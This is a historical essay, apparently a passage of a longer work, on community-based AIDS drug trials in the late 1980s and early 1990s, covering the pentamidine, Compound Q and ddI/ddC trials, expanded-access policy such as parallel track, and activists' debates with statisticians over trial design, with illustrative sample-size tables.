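Both groups became known for their work on pentamidine. Doctors already used it by injection to treat pneumocystis pneumonia, often with bad side effects. If a patient breathed it in as a mist, most of the drug would stay in the lungs, where the infection usually was. By 1987 this was becoming standard practice in San Francisco to prevent the pneumonia, though the evidence for it was anecdotal. Insurers would not pay for an unproven treatment, so only people with money could get it.

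In May 1987, NIAID's own trials were still a year from enrolling anyone. Michael Callen, a CRI board member, went with other activists to ask Fauci for federal guidelines recommending pentamidine in the meantime. Fauci refused because there were no data showing that it worked. Callen went back to New York and told his board, "We're going to have to test it ourselves."

Fauci was right about the data on pentamidine. But doctors also had an older, cheaper pill that combines trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. A trial published in 1977 had shown that it prevented the same pneumonia in children with cancer. Sonnabend (2009), in *The long road to PCP prophylaxis in AIDS*, wrote that many lives were shortened before officials recommended prevention in 1989. His complaint is fair, though guidelines for the pill in 1987 would have had to rely on evidence from cancer patients, who reacted badly to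 it less often than people with HIV did. As late as June 1989, CDC's *Guidelines for Prophylaxis Against Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia* could cite only one controlled trial of the pill in people with HIV. In that trial of 60 patients, half of those on the pill had adverse reactions, though only five had to stop taking it.

In April 1987 the Consortium asked NIAID to pay for travelling research nurses and a trial of three doses of inhaled pentamidine. The application got a low score for being, as Abrams put it, "too novel and too community-based". The doctors had already started the trial in July, hoping NIAID would fund it. Within eight weeks 69 of them had enrolled 444 patients, more than NIAID's national network had in all its trials that April. Emergency money from the University of California saved the study, and the manufacturer, Lyphomed, later added support.

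*Aerosolized pentamidine for prophylaxis against Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia* (Leoung, Feigal and colleagues, 1990) reports on a trial that followed 408 patients at twelve treatment centres until death or the end of 1988. Nobody received a placebo, and both patients and doctors knew the dose. The trial included 237 patients who had already had the pneumonia once and 55 who had Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in AIDS. The remaining 116 had AIDS or AIDS-related complex without either condition.

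| Dose | Total over four weeks | Episodes of pneumonia after one year | Confirmed episodes during treatment, at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg every two weeks | 60 mg | 33 in 135 patients (24%) | 22 |
| 150 mg every two weeks | 300 mg | 25 in 134 patients (19%) | between 8 and 22 |
| 300 mg every four weeks | 300 mg | 18 in 139 patients (13%) | 8 |

The final counts are lower than the interim ones, probably because the investigators left out unconfirmed cases and those that arose after a patient stopped treatment. Leoung and colleagues calculated that if pentamidine did nothing, a gap as large as 22 to 8 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The two larger regimens, which delivered the same total amount, did not differ significantly.

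A trial without a placebo can therefore show that a drug works, provided the doses differ enough and one is clearly better, but not how much better the drug is than no treatment. If 30 milligrams did some good, the comparison understated the benefit of 300. The trial was also uninformative about people who had never had the pneumonia, because only 13 of the 76 episodes in the first year were first attacks. Knowing the dose could have changed what patients did, for instance if those on 30 milligrams bought more, but it would have had less effect on whether a doctor found pneumocystis in their lungs.

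The San Francisco evidence was weaker on safety. The Consortium had no staff to collect data, so the participating doctors filled in no forms. Therapists at the treatment centres recorded each dose, patients noted bad reactions, and staff later searched medical charts for cases of pneumonia. Abrams said this left the Consortium without proper toxicity data. The CRI's own study did collect such data, along with chest X-rays and lung function tests. FDA officials reviewed the CRI's methods and paperwork at its New York offices and were satisfied. The agency then combined San Francisco's evidence that the drug worked with New York's evidence that it was safe, which Abrams called "rather creative".

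The FDA allowed wider use of the drug in February 1989 and approved it in June. According to the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter, the application also included a NIAID-supported study of which patients were at risk, so Epstein slightly overstates when he calls this the first approval in the agency's history to rest solely on data from community research. The NIAID-supported study mattered because the San Francisco trial could not show when to begin preventive treatment. CDC cited a cohort of gay and bisexual men in which 24 percent of those with a CD4 count below 200 caught the pneumonia within a year, and 200 became the threshold for treatment.

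Still, the doctors had their one-year analysis by the summer of 1988, when NIAID was just enrolling its first patients. The drug turned out to be second best. Pink Sheet's *Aerosolized pentamidine failure rate* reported that the recommended dose failed in 13 percent of patients, and in 20 to 25 percent in longer studies. Inhaled pentamidine also did not protect the body outside the lungs, where pneumocystis sometimes spreads. A 2020 guideline for cancer patients, *Primary prophylaxis of bacterial infections and Pneumocystis jirovecii pneumonia*, makes the combination pill the first choice and keeps inhaled pentamidine for people who cannot take it.

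The community groups had tested the treatment their patients were already using, but not whether it was the best one. A research group in Newark took up that question because three quarters of its clinic patients arrived without insurance and could not afford pentamidine or the equipment to inhale it. The group began a trial of the pill and enrolled more than 60 people in under two months.

### Compound Q

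The next drug, trichosanthin or Compound Q, was much less familiar. It is a protein from a Chinese plant that doctors in China had used to induce abortions and treat cancer, and in the test tube it killed cells infected with HIV. In May 1989 Paul Volberding began an official trial at San Francisco General, starting with very small doses and planning to take at least 18 months. Patients were already importing the drug and injecting it without supervision. Delaney and the San Francisco immunologist Alan Levin decided to run a faster study without FDA permission or an ethics board. Frontline's January 1990 television report *The Trial of Compound Q* follows the first patients. Delaney handed them the drug outside the doctor's office to get around the law against doctors supplying it for a trial.

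Each patient was to receive three infusions over about three weeks. Some doses were 17 times as large as those in the hospital trial, according to Time's *Guerrilla Drug Trials*. After the first infusion white-cell counts rose, and Levin expected to know within two months whether the drug worked. On the eighth day, after his second infusion, a patient named Tandy Belew became badly confused. Another, Norman Watkins, ran a high fever and had trouble walking. Levin wanted to stop giving second infusions, but Delaney thought they might change the dose and let patients decide. When Delaney pointed out that the blood tests showed no harm, Levin answered that he was seeing evidence of harm in the patients who came in.

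In an ordinary trial, a monitoring board with no stake in the drug would have settled this. Here the two men who had started the study had to decide, and they went on with healthier patients. In late June the press learned that a man had come out of a coma and then choked to death on his vomit. The FDA opened an investigation, and Project Inform suspended the trial. In August the agency wrote to Delaney that the study was illegal and should stop, and that it looked forward to working with him.

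By then 51 people had taken part. *A phase I/II study of trichosanthin treatment of HIV disease* (1990) gives the final results. The largest dose that patients could tolerate was about 30 micrograms per kilogram. Six patients had changes in their mental state. Two of them fell into comas, and one of those two died. These reactions did not depend on the dose, which undercuts Delaney's idea of continuing with a smaller one. The study was useful as a warning because Levin and Delaney found within weeks that the drug could damage the mind, but Belew and Watkins were harmed in the process.

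The Compound Q study was close to worthless as evidence of benefit. Ten of 18 patients who began with high levels of p24, a protein from the virus, had lower levels a month later. But p24 levels vary, and people selected for a high reading will tend to have a lower one next time. CD4 counts also rose, but only in patients who had all three infusions, and the patients who had done worst were the ones who stopped early. Without a control group, the investigators could not tell whether the drug had caused either change. The lack of a control group also made the deaths hard to interpret. Watkins, who had said he was probably going to die anyway, died later that year, and nobody could say whether Compound Q had hastened his death.

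The shortcut also saved less time than its organisers had hoped. Delaney announced preliminary results in September 1989, with data on the drug's effects for 34 of the 51 patients, but the full paper did not come out until December 1990, about 19 months after the first infusion. By then the FDA had approved a second Project Inform study, which used a purified version of the drug and, unlike the first, was randomised. According to Pink Sheet's *Genelabs GLQ223 Will Be Used in Community-Based AIDS Trial*, one group would get the drug every three weeks and the other every six, while both kept taking their other medicines. Better evidence came in 1993 from the manufacturer's trial of 148 patients, who received AZT, Compound Q or both. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that Compound Q alone reduced the amount of virus more than AZT did but did not significantly slow the disease.

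The pentamidine trial gave an answer and the Compound Q study did not, but neither used a placebo, so its absence does not explain the difference. The Consortium randomly assigned doses of a drug whose dangers doctors mostly knew, and counted cases of a common pneumonia. Levin and Delaney tested an unfamiliar drug with no comparison group, using laboratory readings taken over two months.

### The federal community programme

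In 1988 a presidential commission on the epidemic urged the government to fund community research directly. The following year NIAID set up the Community Programs for Clinical Research on AIDS (CPCRA), with six million dollars for 18 groups, or about 330,000 dollars each. More than 40 groups existed by then. Melanie Thompson, who ran the one in Atlanta, told the National Commission on AIDS that only about ten of the 193 pages in the request for proposals mattered. Answering it cost her group some 3,000 dollars and delayed several of its trials, and other groups had filed the document away. The programme was meant for doctors who had never run trials, but its application process favoured those who had dealt with government contracts before.

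Participating doctors had more trouble with the paperwork of research than with its ethics. When the Consortium surveyed members who had not joined its trials, their main reason was lack of time, followed by fear of paperwork. Hardly anyone objected to asking for consent or to being both a patient's doctor and investigator. To solve the problem, the groups sent nurses from office to office to examine patients alongside the doctor and fill in the forms. One Atlanta nurse bought glasses for a man who could not see well enough to read his consent form. Patients in the CPCRA's trials still had to pay for their own visits and laboratory tests, which the ACTG covered for its subjects, so some of the people who most needed a trial could not afford to join one.

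Congress extended the programme's authorisation to 1996 in the *Terry Beirn Community Based AIDS Research Initiative Act of 1991*. The network produced large trials, including a 1996 comparison of AZT alone with AZT plus either of two related drugs in people with advanced disease. It later had 15 research units and its own statistical centre. When NIAID reorganised its networks in 2006, the CPCRA stopped being a separate programme, and many of its investigators moved into an international network called INSIGHT.

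### Which questions suit a doctor's office

According to the grants database Grantome, the programme's official mission was to test treatments that were widely used or might be, in ordinary primary care, with clear outcomes and no specialised equipment. The pentamidine trial fits that description well, as does the CPCRA's early plan to test drugs against toxoplasmosis, a brain infection too uncommon for any one hospital to study but common enough across a network of clinics. Doctors' offices are good at finding many patients quickly, including people whom university hospitals did not reach. George Perez, who ran the Newark group, said that some of his patients would not travel ten miles to New York for a trial but would join one through their own doctor.

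A trial needs a laboratory network when it depends on tests that an ordinary office cannot do, or when a patient may need intensive care at short notice. This includes trials that give a new drug to people for the first time, and studies of how long a drug stays in the blood or whether it reduces the virus. The number of patients is a poor guide to whether a trial needs such a network. *A randomized trial of three antipneumocystis agents* (1995) reported an ACTG study in which 843 people took one of three drugs to prevent a first attack of pneumocystis pneumonia, and everyone knew who was taking which drug. Little in that design required a university hospital, apart from a CD4 count to decide who could join.

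## Giving patients unapproved drugs while trials continue

The community groups and NIAID both needed patients to join their drug trials, and many patients joined only to get the drug. Activists wanted companies to give experimental drugs to dying people while the trials went on. Researchers feared that if patients could get a drug outside a trial, few would risk getting a placebo, and nobody would find out whether the drug worked.

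### Would early access empty the trials?

Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's division of antiviral drugs, argued in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, that making unproved drugs widely available "would slow or even halt the completion of controlled clinical trials". A patient who is certain to get the drug outside a trial has little reason to join one for a half chance of getting it. Recruitment slows, the trial finishes late or never, and every later patient has to choose a treatment without knowing whether the drug works. Epstein reports that Cooper sympathised with the individual patient but thought that the benefit to the greater number had to come first.

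Martin Delaney of Project Inform answered on both moral and practical grounds. He called it "morally offensive" to use access to treatment to force people into studies. He also told the Infectious Diseases Society of America in 1988 that restricting access was already destroying research. Study centres, he said, were reporting that patients bribed their way into trials, secretly took other drugs, shared their pills, and dropped out once they learned they were on placebo. He argued that if these patients could get the drug elsewhere, the remaining volunteers would be there out of altruism or for the free medical care, and would have less reason to break the rules.

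Cooper worried about how many people would join a trial, and Delaney worried about how many participants would follow its rules. Both numbers affect how long a trial takes, so their arguments can be compared.

### What cheating costs a trial

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 percent of patients on placebo will develop a serious infection during a trial, and that the drug cuts this to 10 percent. The investigators want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual one-in-twenty test and allowing for the drug to be either better or worse than placebo. A standard formula gives the number of patients they need in each arm:

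n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who fall ill in the placebo and drug arms. The 1.96 comes from the one-in-twenty test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196 patients per arm.

If a quarter of the placebo patients secretly take the drug and get its full benefit, the placebo arm's rate of illness falls to 17.5 percent, because three quarters of the arm still has a 20 percent risk and one quarter has a 10 percent risk. If a quarter of the patients in the drug arm also go without the drug, perhaps because they gave their pills away, that arm's rate rises to 12.5 percent.

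| Illustrative case | Ill on placebo | Ill on drug | Patients needed per arm | Chance of detecting the effect with only 196 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the rules | 20% | 10% | 196 | 80% |
| A quarter of the placebo arm takes the drug | 17.5% | 10% | 327 | 58% |
| A quarter of the drug arm also goes without | 17.5% | 12.5% | 796 | 28% |

The formula divides by the square of the gap between the arms, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If the investigators did not know about the cheating and enrolled only 196 patients per arm, they would probably conclude that a useful drug had failed.

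The same figures show when early access would be worth the recruits it drew away. If early access ended all the cheating in the last row, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients, so it could lose up to three quarters of its recruits and still finish on time. In the middle row, it could lose up to 40 percent. But if only one placebo patient in twenty were taking the drug, the trial would need about 215 patients per arm, and losing a tenth of its recruits would cancel the gain from ending the cheating. Delaney's practical argument therefore depends on cheating having been common.

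Blood tests suggest that cheating with AZT was uncommon. The best evidence comes from ACTG 019, which followed about 1,500 people without symptoms for an average of 55 weeks. Paul Volberding, who led the trial, said that sharing had been "an incredibly small problem". But AZT leaves the blood within hours, so the tests could miss occasional use, and they could not detect other drugs. One man on placebo in ACTG 019 told a reporter that he was taking dextran sulfate, an unapproved drug from the underground. Undetected cheating would normally make a drug look weaker than it is, yet ACTG 019 found a benefit. Cheating does the most damage in trials that find no difference, because nobody can then tell whether the drug failed or cheating hid its benefit.

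ACTG 019 is also some evidence against Cooper's view. About 1,500 people joined the trial, in which one in three received a placebo, even though AZT was on sale throughout and some doctors were already prescribing it to people without symptoms. But AZT cost thousands of dollars a year in a pharmacy and nothing in the trial, so a free supply outside the trial would have been much stronger competition.

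### Buyers clubs and the first new rules

Doctors gave patients unapproved drugs outside trials before the AIDS epidemic, as Nichols (1991) describes in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*. From 1962 until the early 1980s, a doctor with a gravely ill patient could telephone the FDA and ask for an experimental drug. Officials usually agreed if the manufacturer would supply it, the doctor would prescribe it, the patient consented, and there was some reason to think the drug was neither fraudulent nor poisonous. Fauci therefore overstated when he told Lederman and Greenspan (2024), in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, that it had been impossible to get a drug outside a trial. But the telephone system mostly helped patients whose doctors knew which drugs were being studied.

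In 1985, after the press reported that Americans were going to Paris for a drug called HPA-23, the FDA said it would allow case-by-case access to HPA-23 and other experimental AIDS antivirals. The French had already stopped giving HPA-23 to some patients because it damaged the blood and liver. FDA officials became reluctant to grant access to AIDS drugs on the basis of a few telephone calls, partly because the drugs could be toxic and partly because the officials feared a flood of requests.

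Buyers clubs sold unapproved drugs, such as dextran sulfate that couriers flew in from Japan, alongside alternative remedies. By October 1987, Project Inform's newsletter listed ten clubs in the United States, one in Vancouver and one in London. They operated in a legal grey area, but they gave patients an alternative to sellers who were only after their money. Frank Young, the FDA commissioner, admitted that strict enforcement was hardly practical when AZT was the only approved drug.

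**The Treatment IND.** In 1987 the FDA made a version of its old telephone practice a written rule. An IND, or investigational new drug application, is a company's request to test a drug in people. Under a Treatment IND, a company could also give the drug to patients outside its trials if they had a serious or life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative. The company had to show that the drug was reasonably safe and "may be effective". It also had to be seeking approval and have controlled trials under way or finished.

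By March 1990 the FDA had approved 18 Treatment INDs, for conditions ranging from AIDS to breathing failure in newborns, and almost 20,000 patients had received drugs through them. Activists complained that officials read "may be effective" almost as strictly as the standard for approval. By their account, all but one of the programmes had merely covered the gap between the end of a drug's trials and its approval. They wanted patients to get drugs sooner, and they wanted a way for people turned away from the trials to get them too.

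The rule also divided politicians along unusual lines. Conservatives who wanted less drug regulation welcomed it, while Henry Waxman, a liberal congressman and normally an ally of AIDS groups, objected. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that it looked forward to hearing him explain himself to people with AIDS in his West Hollywood constituency.

**Importing for personal use.** In July 1988 Young spoke in Boston to about a thousand people, including three rows of ACT UP members with signs accusing the FDA of killing them. He surprised the audience by announcing that patients could now import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. He told a reporter that he would not be the commissioner who robbed dying people of hope. An official in the government's AIDS programme suggested to *Science* that Young had gone "temporarily insane".

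The policy allowed much of what patients and couriers were already doing. It could help only with drugs sold abroad, so it was no use to a patient who wanted a new compound that an American company was supplying only to its trials. It also produced no information about whether the drugs worked. Activists went ahead with plans for the October demonstration at FDA headquarters.

### Parallel track

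Jim Eigo and other members of ACT UP New York proposed a more systematic solution. When a drug entered its main trials, the manufacturer would also supply it free to people who were not in them, on a parallel track. Burroughs Wellcome had given AZT to thousands of patients in late 1986, but only after its trial had ended. Eigo's group wanted companies to start supplying drugs before anyone knew whether they worked.

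Fauci had heard Delaney's 1988 speech to the infectious-disease specialists. In June 1989, at the international AIDS conference in Montreal, he met Larry Kramer, who had called him "an incompetent idiot" in print. Kramer strengthened Fauci's support for the proposal, and later that month Fauci endorsed it publicly at a meeting in San Francisco. He told reporters he had once worried that no patients would enter a trial if they could get the drug outside it, but he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads". He had not cleared the announcement with the rest of the government, and later said he had planned to apologise if necessary.

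As first described, the programme would have covered patients "unwilling or unable" to join a trial, but the draft policy that officials wrote that autumn covered only those who were unable. A patient qualified if he failed the trial's entry criteria, was too sick to take part, or would suffer undue hardship by joining, for example because he lived too far away. His doctor also had to show that approved treatments were unsuitable or had stopped working.

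Excluding people who were unwilling to join the trial from the parallel track largely answered Cooper's objection, because someone who could join the trial could not get the drug on the parallel track instead. The draft also barred a company from releasing its drug until the FDA had approved the plans for a controlled Phase II trial, which had to start enrolling no later than the release. The company had to estimate how the programme would affect enrolment and say how it would monitor the trial's progress. Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher who supported expanded access, wanted to go further and secure a trial's enrolment before any release, according to Pink Sheet.

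The same change weakened the proposal as an answer to Delaney's moral objection. Edwards (2013) points out in *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* that patients who were eligible for a trial still could not choose the drug. Their only lawful way to get it was to join the trial and risk being assigned to the control arm. Parallel track also required some evidence of benefit and a workable starting dose, so it did not help people who were dying while a drug was in its first trials.

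The government took almost three years after Fauci's announcement to settle the policy. Nichols records that it published the proposal in May 1990 and met to discuss the public's comments that September. The final version came out in April 1992. Thousands of patients then received d4T, a relative of AZT, under the policy before the FDA approved the drug in 1994. In 2009 the FDA issued a broader rule on expanded access for treatment, which took effect that October (FDA 2009).

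### What happened to the ddI trials

The first large test of this approach began in autumn 1989, before there was a policy. Bristol-Myers started giving away ddI, another relative of AZT, while NIAID was opening trials of it. By October 1991, when the FDA approved the drug, more than 20,000 people had received it outside the trials. NIAID's main trial comparing ddI with AZT in people already taking AZT enrolled 913 patients, and a companion trial in people who had taken little or no AZT enrolled 617. So at least thirteen people got the drug outside the trials for every person who enrolled in one of these two.

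The trials still enrolled enough people to finish. The 913-patient trial was complete by April 1992, even though the FDA had approved ddI the previous October. Members of the FDA's advisory committee had feared that participants would leave and ask their own doctors for the drug. Patients in both arms were getting an active drug, which probably helped keep them in the trial.

Opponents of parallel track worried that it would draw people away from the trials. At a 1990 meeting of trial specialists, Eigo instead attributed slow recruitment to strict eligibility rules. One New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for the ddI trials and found three who were eligible. Giving the other 147 the drug elsewhere would not have reduced enrollment, since the trials would not have accepted them. A single site cannot show how typical this was, but it does show that a trial can lack patients even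 in a city where many people want its drug.

We do not know whether the ddI trials would have filled faster without the free programme, because the two began at about the same time and there is no earlier recruitment rate to compare. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* (Matthews and Iltis, 2015) says that wider access to experimental AIDS drugs reduced enrolment in trials and made them slower and less rigorous. It still considers the compromise better than the earlier situation, when patients were sharing trial pills and taking untested drugs on their own.

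Their stronger example for Cooper's side comes from breast cancer. In the 1990s, some doctors treated advanced cases with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. Patients sued insurers who refused to pay, and many insurers began paying. Women who wanted the treatment then had little reason to risk the control arm of a trial, and the trials took far longer than they should have. They eventually showed that the transplants did not prolong life, and that some patients had died sooner than they would have on standard treatment.

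Cooper's prediction came true for breast cancer, where a woman whose insurer would pay could have a transplant whether or not she qualified for a trial. The parallel track draft, by contrast, excluded patients who could join a trial. The ddI trials are weaker evidence against her than they first appear, because activists had originally asked for something closer to what the breast cancer patients had.

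The ddI programme was much less useful for learning about the drug itself. In March 1990, newspapers reported that patients in the expanded access programme were dying at a much higher rate than those in the trials. One Harvard faculty member called the death rates "an absolute disgrace". The FDA, Bristol-Myers and patient advocates replied that the programme's patients had been sicker to begin with. That was very likely true, since being too sick for a trial was one way to qualify. But the death rate would also have been high if ddI had been killing some patients, and, as with Compound Q, there was no control group to show whether it was.

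### Bootleg ddC

The third drug in this family, ddC, was a harder test of Cooper's argument because activists could get it without the manufacturer's help. Chemists could make it cheaply from common ingredients. In June 1990, researchers reported on ACTG 106, a trial in which 56 people took AZT and ddC together. CD4 counts rose by an average of about 120 in patients on the higher doses, who had started with fewer than 100. The researchers had designed the trial only to find a safe dose, without a control group, but many patients and doctors considered the result reason enough to use the combination.

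Hoffmann-La Roche, which owned ddC, had its own expanded access programme, but doctors had to fill out complicated paperwork certifying that a patient had already failed on both AZT and ddI, so underground laboratories began making the drug for the buyers clubs. Derek Hodel, who ran one of the New York clubs, estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking bootleg ddC by late 1991. There was no official count, and Hodel knew his own club's sales better than the national total. But Marcus Conant, a San Francisco doctor, said that up to 300 of his own patients were taking it, so the total was certainly in the thousands.

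Hoffmann-La Roche complained about its patent and the quality of the underground product. Thomas Chalmers, a trial expert at Harvard, called the clubs' sales the most serious step backward he had seen in a long time. The FDA mostly tolerated the sales. John James thought this might be the best available course, because the agency had no way to let people have a drug without seeming to recommend it. He argued that with only one small study available, it would have been wrong either to tell tens of thousands of people to take ddC or to forbid it to people who had weighed the evidence.

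Meanwhile NIAID was running ACTG 155, a blinded trial that compared AZT alone, ddC alone and the two together. Someone assigned to AZT alone could buy ddC from a club for very little, and nobody checked whether he was eligible for a trial. This did not stop ACTG 155 from enrolling about 1,000 people and reporting its results in 1993, a year after the FDA approved ddC. But it made the comparison less reliable, because any patient assigned to AZT alone who secretly added ddC would have narrowed the gap between the arms, as in the middle row of the table.

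## Changing how the trials were designed

Parallel track gave drugs to people whom the trials turned away, but it left the trials themselves unchanged. Activists also wanted to change the tr/ial rules so that more people could join and fewer would have a reason to cheat. To do this, they had to argue about statistics, and they found allies among the government's own statisticians.

### The statisticians' working group

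At the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, activists from New York handed out ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), which listed twelve principles for testing AIDS drugs. It reported that about 7,000 Americans had joined an AIDS trial, less than half of one percent of those with HIV, and attributed the low enrollment partly to bad trial design.

Susan Ellenberg, who ran the biostatistics branch of NIAID's AIDS division, had spent six years on cancer trials at the NCI before joining NIAID in 1988. She went down to a courtyard to get a copy of ACT UP's research agenda and remembered being almost afraid to approach the men handing it out, who wore muscle shirts and earrings. Most of the notes she wrote in the margins expressed dismay at the activists' misunderstandings, but some of the proposals were so sensible that she was surprised NIAID was not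 already following them. Peter Staley's claim in POZ's *1989 ACT UP AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (2014) that the document "wowed" researchers is a little generous. Still, Ellenberg recalled thinking that "these people should be our partners, not our enemies", according to The Cancer Letter's *Susan Ellenberg started out as a high school math teacher* (2024).

Ellenberg showed the document to a group of statisticians who had been meeting to discuss AIDS trials. David Byar, who headed a statistics branch at the NCI, said that nobody watching the meeting through a window would have taken them for statisticians. Ellenberg then invited activists to join, with Fauci's consent. According to the National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation*, however, she organised a conference on trial design in November 1989 and only afterwards formed the working group. The meetings grew from 25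 people to more than a hundred, according to the FDA's *Susan Ellenberg*. *Issues in the design of drug trials for AIDS* (Green, Ellenberg and colleagues, 1990) was an early report from the statisticians' discussions. One of its nine authors was Rebecca Smith, the ACT UP member who had helped to write the booklet for trial volunteers.

Ellenberg and Mark Harrington both credited Byar with bridging the two sides. Byar was blunt with everyone, but he would explain the logic of a controlled trial until his listeners understood it. He died of AIDS in August 1991.

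The ACTG opened up more slowly. Activists came uninvited to its November 1989 meeting, and Harrington (1993) recalled in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research* that they were not warmly welcomed. In July 1990 Fauci announced that activists would have representatives on every ACTG committee. The representatives came from a new Community Constituency Group, which eventually had 24 members, and each trial site had to set up its own community advisory board. The arguments continued, and Harrington wrote in 1993 that many of the original criticisms still applied.

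### Who could join

Trial protocols excluded some patients, such as those with abnormal results on certain blood tests or those who had already taken particular drugs. Investigators set these rules because similar patients are easier to compare, so a trial may need fewer of them, and exposing more people than necessary to an untested drug is hard to justify. The drug may also do more harm to a patient whose liver is already failing.

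Such rules suited AIDS badly, because most patients with advanced disease had several illnesses at once. At a 1990 panel, Jim Eigo raised the case of the New York ddI site, where three in every 150 people were eligible (Hoth, Finkelstein and colleagues, 1992, *Studying treatments for AIDS*). At that rate, investigators would have to screen 10,000 people to enroll 200. NIAID's main ddI trial eventually enrolled 913, which would have taken more than 45,000 screenings, so other sites must have found a higher share of eligible people or the rules must have loosened. Still, the rules were unusually strict even for an AIDS trial, and enrollment at first fell well short of projections.

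Some of the criteria did little to protect anyone. Harrington described a worthwhile trial that was enrolling at a "snail's pace" because participants had to test positive for p24, a viral protein that often does not show up in the blood of people with AIDS. Other trials compared a new drug with AZT and so excluded people who could not tolerate AZT, who by ACT UP's estimate were half of all people with AIDS. ACT UP wanted each of these trials to add an arm, without random assignment, in which these people could take the new drug. The extra arm would have shown little about whether the drug worked, because there would have been no similar group to compare them with.

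Alvan Feinstein described this as a dispute between "fastidious" researchers, who wanted uniform patients, and "pragmatic" ones, who wanted the mix of patients that doctors see. A drug can pass a fastidious trial and fail a pragmatic one, for example if it helps people with healthy livers but is toxic to people with damaged ones.

Many investigators thought that a varied group of patients would spoil the comparison. Byar replied that it would not if they assigned patients at random from the start, because chance would put about as many people with damaged livers in one arm as in the other.

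Variety may still make the drug's effect harder to see, but this depends on how the patients vary. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a drug halves the risk of a serious infection, and that without it healthier patients have a 10 percent risk and sicker patients a 40 percent risk. The formula used earlier for the cost of cheating gives these numbers:

| Illustrative trial | Ill on placebo | Ill on drug | Patients needed per arm |
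|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients only | 10% | 5% | 432 |
| Half healthier, half sicker | 25% | 12.5% | 149 |
| Half and half, but the drug does nothing for the sicker patients | 25% | 22.5% | 4,540 |

If a drug works equally well in sicker patients, admitting them cuts the number of participants a trial needs by about two thirds, because they fall ill more often and so provide more evidence. If the drug does nothing for them, a trial of ordinary size that includes them would almost certainly miss its benefit to the others. The researchers who wanted uniform groups were right to worry about this, since nobody knows beforehand whether a drug will work equally well in everyone.

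At a 1989 symposium on AIDS trial methods, Paul Volberding said that strict criteria make a trial more efficient, but its results may not apply to most patients, while broad criteria make the results apply more widely but the trial less efficient. The second row shows that broad criteria sometimes don't reduce efficiency. Byar also thought investigators had good reason to study patients with abnormal test results, because doctors would give these patients the drug once it was approved and needed to know whether they could tolerate it.

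Ellenberg recalled that activists and statisticians agreed on broader entry to trials as soon as they began to talk. The activists were angry that people could not get into trials, and the statisticians worried that the results would not apply to anybody.

### Other medicines

Some investigators threatened to expel participants who took even an aspirin without permission. People with advanced AIDS often took ten or more medicines, so if a patient became anaemic, it was hard to tell whether the trial drug, another drug or a combination of the two had caused it.

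These bans could endanger patients. ACT UP charged that federal trials kept denying participants drugs to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia after private doctors had made those drugs standard care. Smith told of a man who wanted to join a trial of a drug for cytomegalovirus, which was threatening his eyesight. His doctor said he would first have to stop taking AZT, which the man believed was holding off dementia. He told Smith that he had to choose between his vision and his sanity. With her support, he kept asking whether there was a medical reason not to take both drugs and whether anyone had studied them together. He eventually joined a new study that alternated them.

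Byar's argument about random assignment applies here too. If patients in both arms are free to take a medicine that prevents pneumonia, it does not favour either arm, but it can mean that the trial needs more patients. In the earlier example, where a drug cut the risk of infection from 20 percent to 10 percent, the investigators needed 196 patients per arm. If a preventive medicine halved both figures, they would need 432, more than twice as many. The alternative is to keep the trial smaller by letting some participants catch a preventable pneumonia.

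Random assignment also makes the arms alike only at the start. If patients on the weaker treatment fall ill more often and so take more additional medicines, the gap between the arms will shrink. Doctors can still use the result to judge what to expect from prescribing the drug in ordinary practice, but it may understate the drug's own effect.

Federal trials at first prohibited alternative remedies such as herbs and special diets. Some patients kept using them without telling anyone, and others refused to join or stay in the trials because of the ban. According to the National Academies, researchers gradually came to tolerate these remedies, partly because they could not account for treatments they did not know about.

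Some activists took the argument for messy trials further than Byar did. Eigo's 1988 proposal for what became parallel track included collecting information on people too sick for the main trials. In the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Jim Eigo Interview* (2004), he called this "dirty data" and said it would have been invaluable. In 1990 Martin Delaney defended his Compound Q study, whose participants were taking other medicines, as "the real-world laboratory". Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, answered that medicine should not go back to "the days of black magic". Byar's reasoning supports letting participants take other medicines, but it depends on random assignment, and Delaney's study had no comparison group. Delaney admitted that year that getting answers took much longer than he had thought.

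### Placebos

ACT UP called placebo trials in AIDS "a medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette" and predicted that nobody with any instinct for self-preservation would join one. The prediction was already wrong, since well over a thousand people had joined ACTG 019, which had a placebo arm. ACT UP wanted investigators to compare each new drug with the standard treatment or, if there was none, with another new drug.

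Comparing a new drug with a proven one is often the only ethical choice. Comparing two unproven drugs is much less useful, because if patients do equally well on both, nobody can tell whether both drugs work or neither does. If patients do better on one, that drug may still not work, because the other may be harmful. Such a trial can also take longer, because it may need more patients. For example, if 20 percent of untreated patients would fall ill, and one new drug cuts this to 10 percent and the other to 15 percent, investigators would need 196 patients per arm to show that the better drug beats a placebo, but 683 per arm to show that it beats the other drug.

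They could instead compare patients on the drug with similar patients from the past, as Mathilde Krim had proposed for AZT. Bruce Burlington of the FDA said the agency frequently accepted such comparisons. The company then had to show that, without the drug, the illness would take the same course now as it had in the earlier patients. This was hard for AIDS because the patients and their care were changing quickly.

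Byar told activists that a placebo was sometimes in patients' best interest, "whether they realize it or not", because it could be the fastest way to get an answer. Eigo said at a 1991 panel that he had at first thought placebos were never needed, but now accepted them when a short trial could settle an important question. Once activists agreed that trial results should determine which drugs people took, they had a strong reason to want answers quickly, even if this sometimes meant using a placebo.

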